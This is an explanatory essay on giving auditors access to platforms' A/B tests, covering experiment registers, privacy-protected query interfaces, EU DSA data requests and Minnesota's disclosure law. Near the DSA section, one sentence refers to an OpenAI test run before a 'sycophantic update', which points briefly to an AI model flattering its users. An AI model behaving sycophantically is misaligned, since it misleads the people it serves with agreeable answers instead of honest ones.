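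**Experimental access.** An auditor who wanted to measure sleep directly could recruit 3,200 teenagers with sleep problems, have the company return a random half to the old ranking, and give all 3,200 sleep trackers for a month. Because this experiment removes a suspected harm, it is easier to justify than giving the new ranking to teenagers who don't yet have it. The experiment might understate the harm, because friends who still had the new ranking could keep messaging the volunteers at 1 a.m. The auditor should also compare the volunteers' feeds with feeds donated by other teenagers, to check that the company tested the ranking everyone else has.

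In this example, the auditor could find strong evidence of a problem without weights, code or a new experiment if the company let them run their own query on data from an old test. They would also need to know that the test had taken place and think to check night-time use.

### Three ways to give outsiders this access

#### A register of experiments

Lubin and Iyer propose that large platforms keep records of their A/B tests and share them. For each test, a platform would record what it changed, which metrics moved, and how the results related to its decision and to the goals of the team and the company. The law could require the metrics to include some that matter to the public, such as measures of bullying or misinformation.

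Approved researchers or a regulator would have regular access to these records. The public would see the results later, once they were too old to help competitors much, but regulators could examine risky changes sooner. Companies with good internal records could give reviewers access to those. The leaked Facebook documents on reshared posts suggest that at least some existing records would be useful.

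A register could also reveal harms that are too small for a single test to detect reliably. Suppose a company runs 100 tests of extra notifications on different people, and each test measures the change in late-night use with a standard error of 0.1%. If extra notifications raise late-night use by 0.05%, a single test is unlikely to show it. But the average of all 100 tests has a standard error of 0.01%, so the rise would be obvious.

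This works only if the register includes the changes the company rejected as well as those it launched. Lubin and Iyer don't specify when a company would have to register a test. If it could wait for the results, it might leave out tests with embarrassing results, so requiring an entry before each test begins would be safer.

#### Queries through a protected interface

Imana and colleagues, who tested Facebook and LinkedIn with paired job advertisements, also designed a way for platforms to answer auditors' questions without exposing their users or code:

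1. The auditor chooses some content, such as two job advertisements, and the groups of users to compare.
2. The platform runs its own model to predict how relevant each item is to each user.
3. An interface adds up the predictions for each group, adds random noise to the totals and returns only those noisy totals.
4. The auditor checks whether the groups differ by more than the noise and ordinary chance could explain.

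The noise provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that the answer reveals very little about whether any one person is in the data. For every set of possible answers S,

Pr(answer in S, with Ana's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer in S, without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives Ana more protection. For a simple count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about three people if ε is 0.5. That hardly matters in a count of 10,000 people but matters a lot in a count of ten.

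Every query reveals a little private information, so the platform has to limit the total. If an auditor divides the same ε of 0.5 among ten queries, the noise in each count rises to about 28 people. The protection therefore reduces accuracy most when auditors study small groups, which is often where the harm is. Imana and colleagues calculated that, for one measure of fairness, an audit with this protection needs at most 6.34 times as many people as one without it, and typically about four times as many.

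The interface shows which people the model predicts will respond to an item, but not how the item affects them. In the sleep example, an auditor could check whether the model gives long videos higher scores for teenagers who open the app at night. The platform could also connect the interface to a different model from the one it normally uses, so auditors would still need covert checks.

Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which auditors write their tests using a mock copy of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. An auditor could write the query about late-night use this way without seeing any teenager's records.

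#### Experiments that outsiders commission

Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that one suggestion at meetings with platforms was for researchers to state their hypotheses and the platforms to test them. Pierri and colleagues are wary of this "independence by permission", partly because Meta didn't disclose its temporary feed changes during the 2020 election study.

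A safer design would give outsiders control of the steps where a company could influence the result:

1. The researchers publish a plan that states the change, the outcomes and the number of participants.
2. An independent board reviews the risks to participants, with stricter rules for children.
3. The researchers generate the random assignment and the platform applies it, so the company can't choose who goes into which group.
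4. The platform logs every other change to either group's feed, including emergency ones.
5. The researchers measure outcomes such as sleep themselves, and combine them with the platform's data in a secure environment.
6. They publish the results, whatever they are.

Commissioned experiments would provide better evidence of harm than the other two designs, but for fewer questions. Each experiment might take months and need thousands of volunteers, while a large platform runs hundreds of its own tests at once. It makes sense for auditors to use the register to find suspicious changes and save commissioned experiments for the most serious.

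### What the law offers now

#### Europe has a right that nobody had used by September

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a platform directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. According to Axel Bruns's blog, snurb.info, X has rejected about three quarters of these requests, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission, in its decision against X, found that charging for this access unlawfully restricts research. The Commission also said in the decision that platforms can't refuse researchers solely because they don't belong to an institution.

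Paragraph 4 covers data the public can't see, which an auditor of A/B tests needs. The Commission set out the procedure in a *delegated act* (detailed rules made under the main law) that took effect on 29 October 2025. The act's preamble lists A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They apply through an online portal. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, most often Ireland, then has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" or explain why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons for the delay.

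The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, and the two can try mediation. A platform's commercial interests may justify stricter security, but they aren't an automatic ground for refusal. The Irish law firm Matheson says a platform may also be able to appeal a request under Irish law.

Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions on applications in late February 2026. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators had not approved any requests by then, almost 11 months after the procedure opened.

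Regulators questioned applicants over several rounds before considering approval. This suggests that vetting has caused most of the delay so far, and it is too early to tell how platforms will respond to approved requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own application in *If at first you don't succeed*.

Applicants also have to know what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete, and Bruns describes those published so far as highly superficial.

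Even an approved request might not reveal the harm in the sleep example. A researcher could ask for the test results and the night-time logs, but if the company had never asked about sleep, it could tell the regulator that it had no sleep data. The procedure gives researchers access to existing data but no right to commission a new experiment.

The scheme now extends beyond social media. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine. In principle, researchers will be able to request the results of tests like the one OpenAI ran before its sycophantic update.

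Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on what platforms choose to share. Boutopoulou notes that X withdrew its free research access in 2023. She also reports that the UK government expects protections like those in Meta's settlement to reach British teenagers, so British researchers would have the same trouble checking them.

#### Minnesota requires companies to publish their tests

Minnesota has gone further on paper. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They have to describe the conditions and report how each one affected users' viewing of, or engagement with, three kinds of content:

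- content that users call high or low quality
- content that does or doesn't match the preferences users have expressed
- content that breaks the platform's rules

In the sleep example, a platform that complied would have to publish the test, so outsiders would know it had taken place. But it wouldn't have to report the effect on sleep, late-night use or teenagers as a group.

Other parts of the law come closer by requiring platforms to publish how much time users at various percentiles, up to the 99.9th, spend on the service and how many notifications they receive during each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. But these figures combine all account holders, so they could hide a rise among teenagers.

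The Minnesota Legislature amended the law in 2026 through *Chapter 111, H.F. No. 4138*, but left the duty to publish experiments unchanged. The act's only new disclosure duty, which starts on 1 July 2027, is to explain how a platform estimates users' ages. The act also bans infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feeds on the accounts of children under 16 (summarised in Davis, 2026, *Social Media Platforms; Minor Account Requirements*). If platforms comply, a harmful change to a personalised feed should no longer reach a 15-year-old in Minnesota, but it could still reach a 17-year-old.

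A court may block the disclosure law. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. NetChoice argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that it takes their trade secrets without compensation. It also argues that the law is vague and objects that it requires data from outside Minnesota.

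The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) reports the reply of the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". Jane Kirtley, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the newspaper that courts have struck down other laws for being vague or too broad.

In July 2026 NetChoice's page on the case still listed its status as "Complaint Filed" and showed no ruling. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) names the judge as Nancy Brasel of the federal district court in Minnesota. It also reports that NetChoice filed a separate lawsuit in April 2026 against the state's requirement for mental-health warnings on social media, so a ruling in that lawsuit wouldn't necessarily decide whether the disclosure law stands.

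Minnesota makes platforms publish their results to everyone, whereas Lubin and Iyer's version would show them to approved reviewers first and the public later. That would weaken the trade-secret argument, though NetChoice could still object to compelled speech.

### What access costs

#### Privacy

Experiment results threaten privacy less than individual records do. As Lubin and Iyer point out, auditors usually need only totals for large groups. The risk rises when an auditor asks about small groups, such as 15-year-olds with insomnia in one town. Adding noise to the results or setting a minimum group size can protect those people, but either makes the harm harder to measure.

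To report results for teenagers, companies also need to know which users are teenagers. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns against keeping more age data than necessary. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms not to store users' estimated ages permanently on the basis of the DSA's child-protection article alone.

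Minnesota, by contrast, will require platforms to keep updating their age estimates for most accounts. One compromise would be to estimate ages for a random sample of the people in a test, calculate the results for teenagers and then delete the estimates. If the estimates were often wrong, adults misclassified as teenagers would make any harm to teenagers look smaller.

#### Trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their algorithms secret, but these are better arguments against publishing the details than against showing them to an auditor. NetChoice's Paul Taske told the Star Tribune that publishing algorithms could help bad actors and hurt American companies' competitiveness. A spammer who knew a feed's exact weights, for example, could design posts to exploit them.

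Casper and colleagues point to safeguards from other industries. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and nuclear inspectors work on site. A company could let auditors use its systems in a secure room or through an interface that prevents them from copying anything. Its own engineers may be a bigger risk than the auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

#### Gaming

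Companies can game published metrics, just as they can game audit scores. Minnesota's law, for example, depends partly on what users call low quality. A platform could report better results by rewording its user survey or by surveying people when they are in a good mood.

Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping the wording of some questions the same and changing others without notice. They could also ask an independent panel the same questions. If the platform's users report sleeping better each year while the panel's members report sleeping worse, the regulator should investigate.

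#### Staff and money

Large platforms already run tests and keep summaries of the results, so registering those tests should be fairly cheap. New surveys would cost more, and commissioned experiments would cost the most because they need engineers, recruitment and ethical review.

The shortage of resources is worse for researchers. Pierri and colleagues describe how researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to pay for the long process of requesting data. They found no dedicated EU funding to solve this problem. Researchers must also apply to each platform separately and meet strict data-security standards. University legal teams are small compared with those of the platforms, some of which alluded to possible legal action in meetings with researchers. A register would achieve little if nobody had time to read it, so the budget should include reviewers' salaries.

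#### Less testing

If companies have to disclose only what they test, they may test less. They could try to keep each experiment below Minnesota's threshold of 1,000 users, but they would learn very little from such small experiments. With 999 people split into two groups, a test can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. Most changes to a large platform have much smaller effects, and companies want to know whether those changes make money.

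Companies would more likely keep testing but stop measuring harm, to avoid creating evidence like Project Mercury's. Requiring them to measure harm in those tests would prevent this.

A company could also release a risky change to everyone without testing it. To prevent this, the law could require a test that measures harm before any major change reaches, say, a million teenagers. This rule would delay some improvements as well as some harmful changes. It would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a wave of false claims after an election. In an emergency, the company could act at once if it logged the change and kept a small random group on the old version, so that researchers could measure the effect later.
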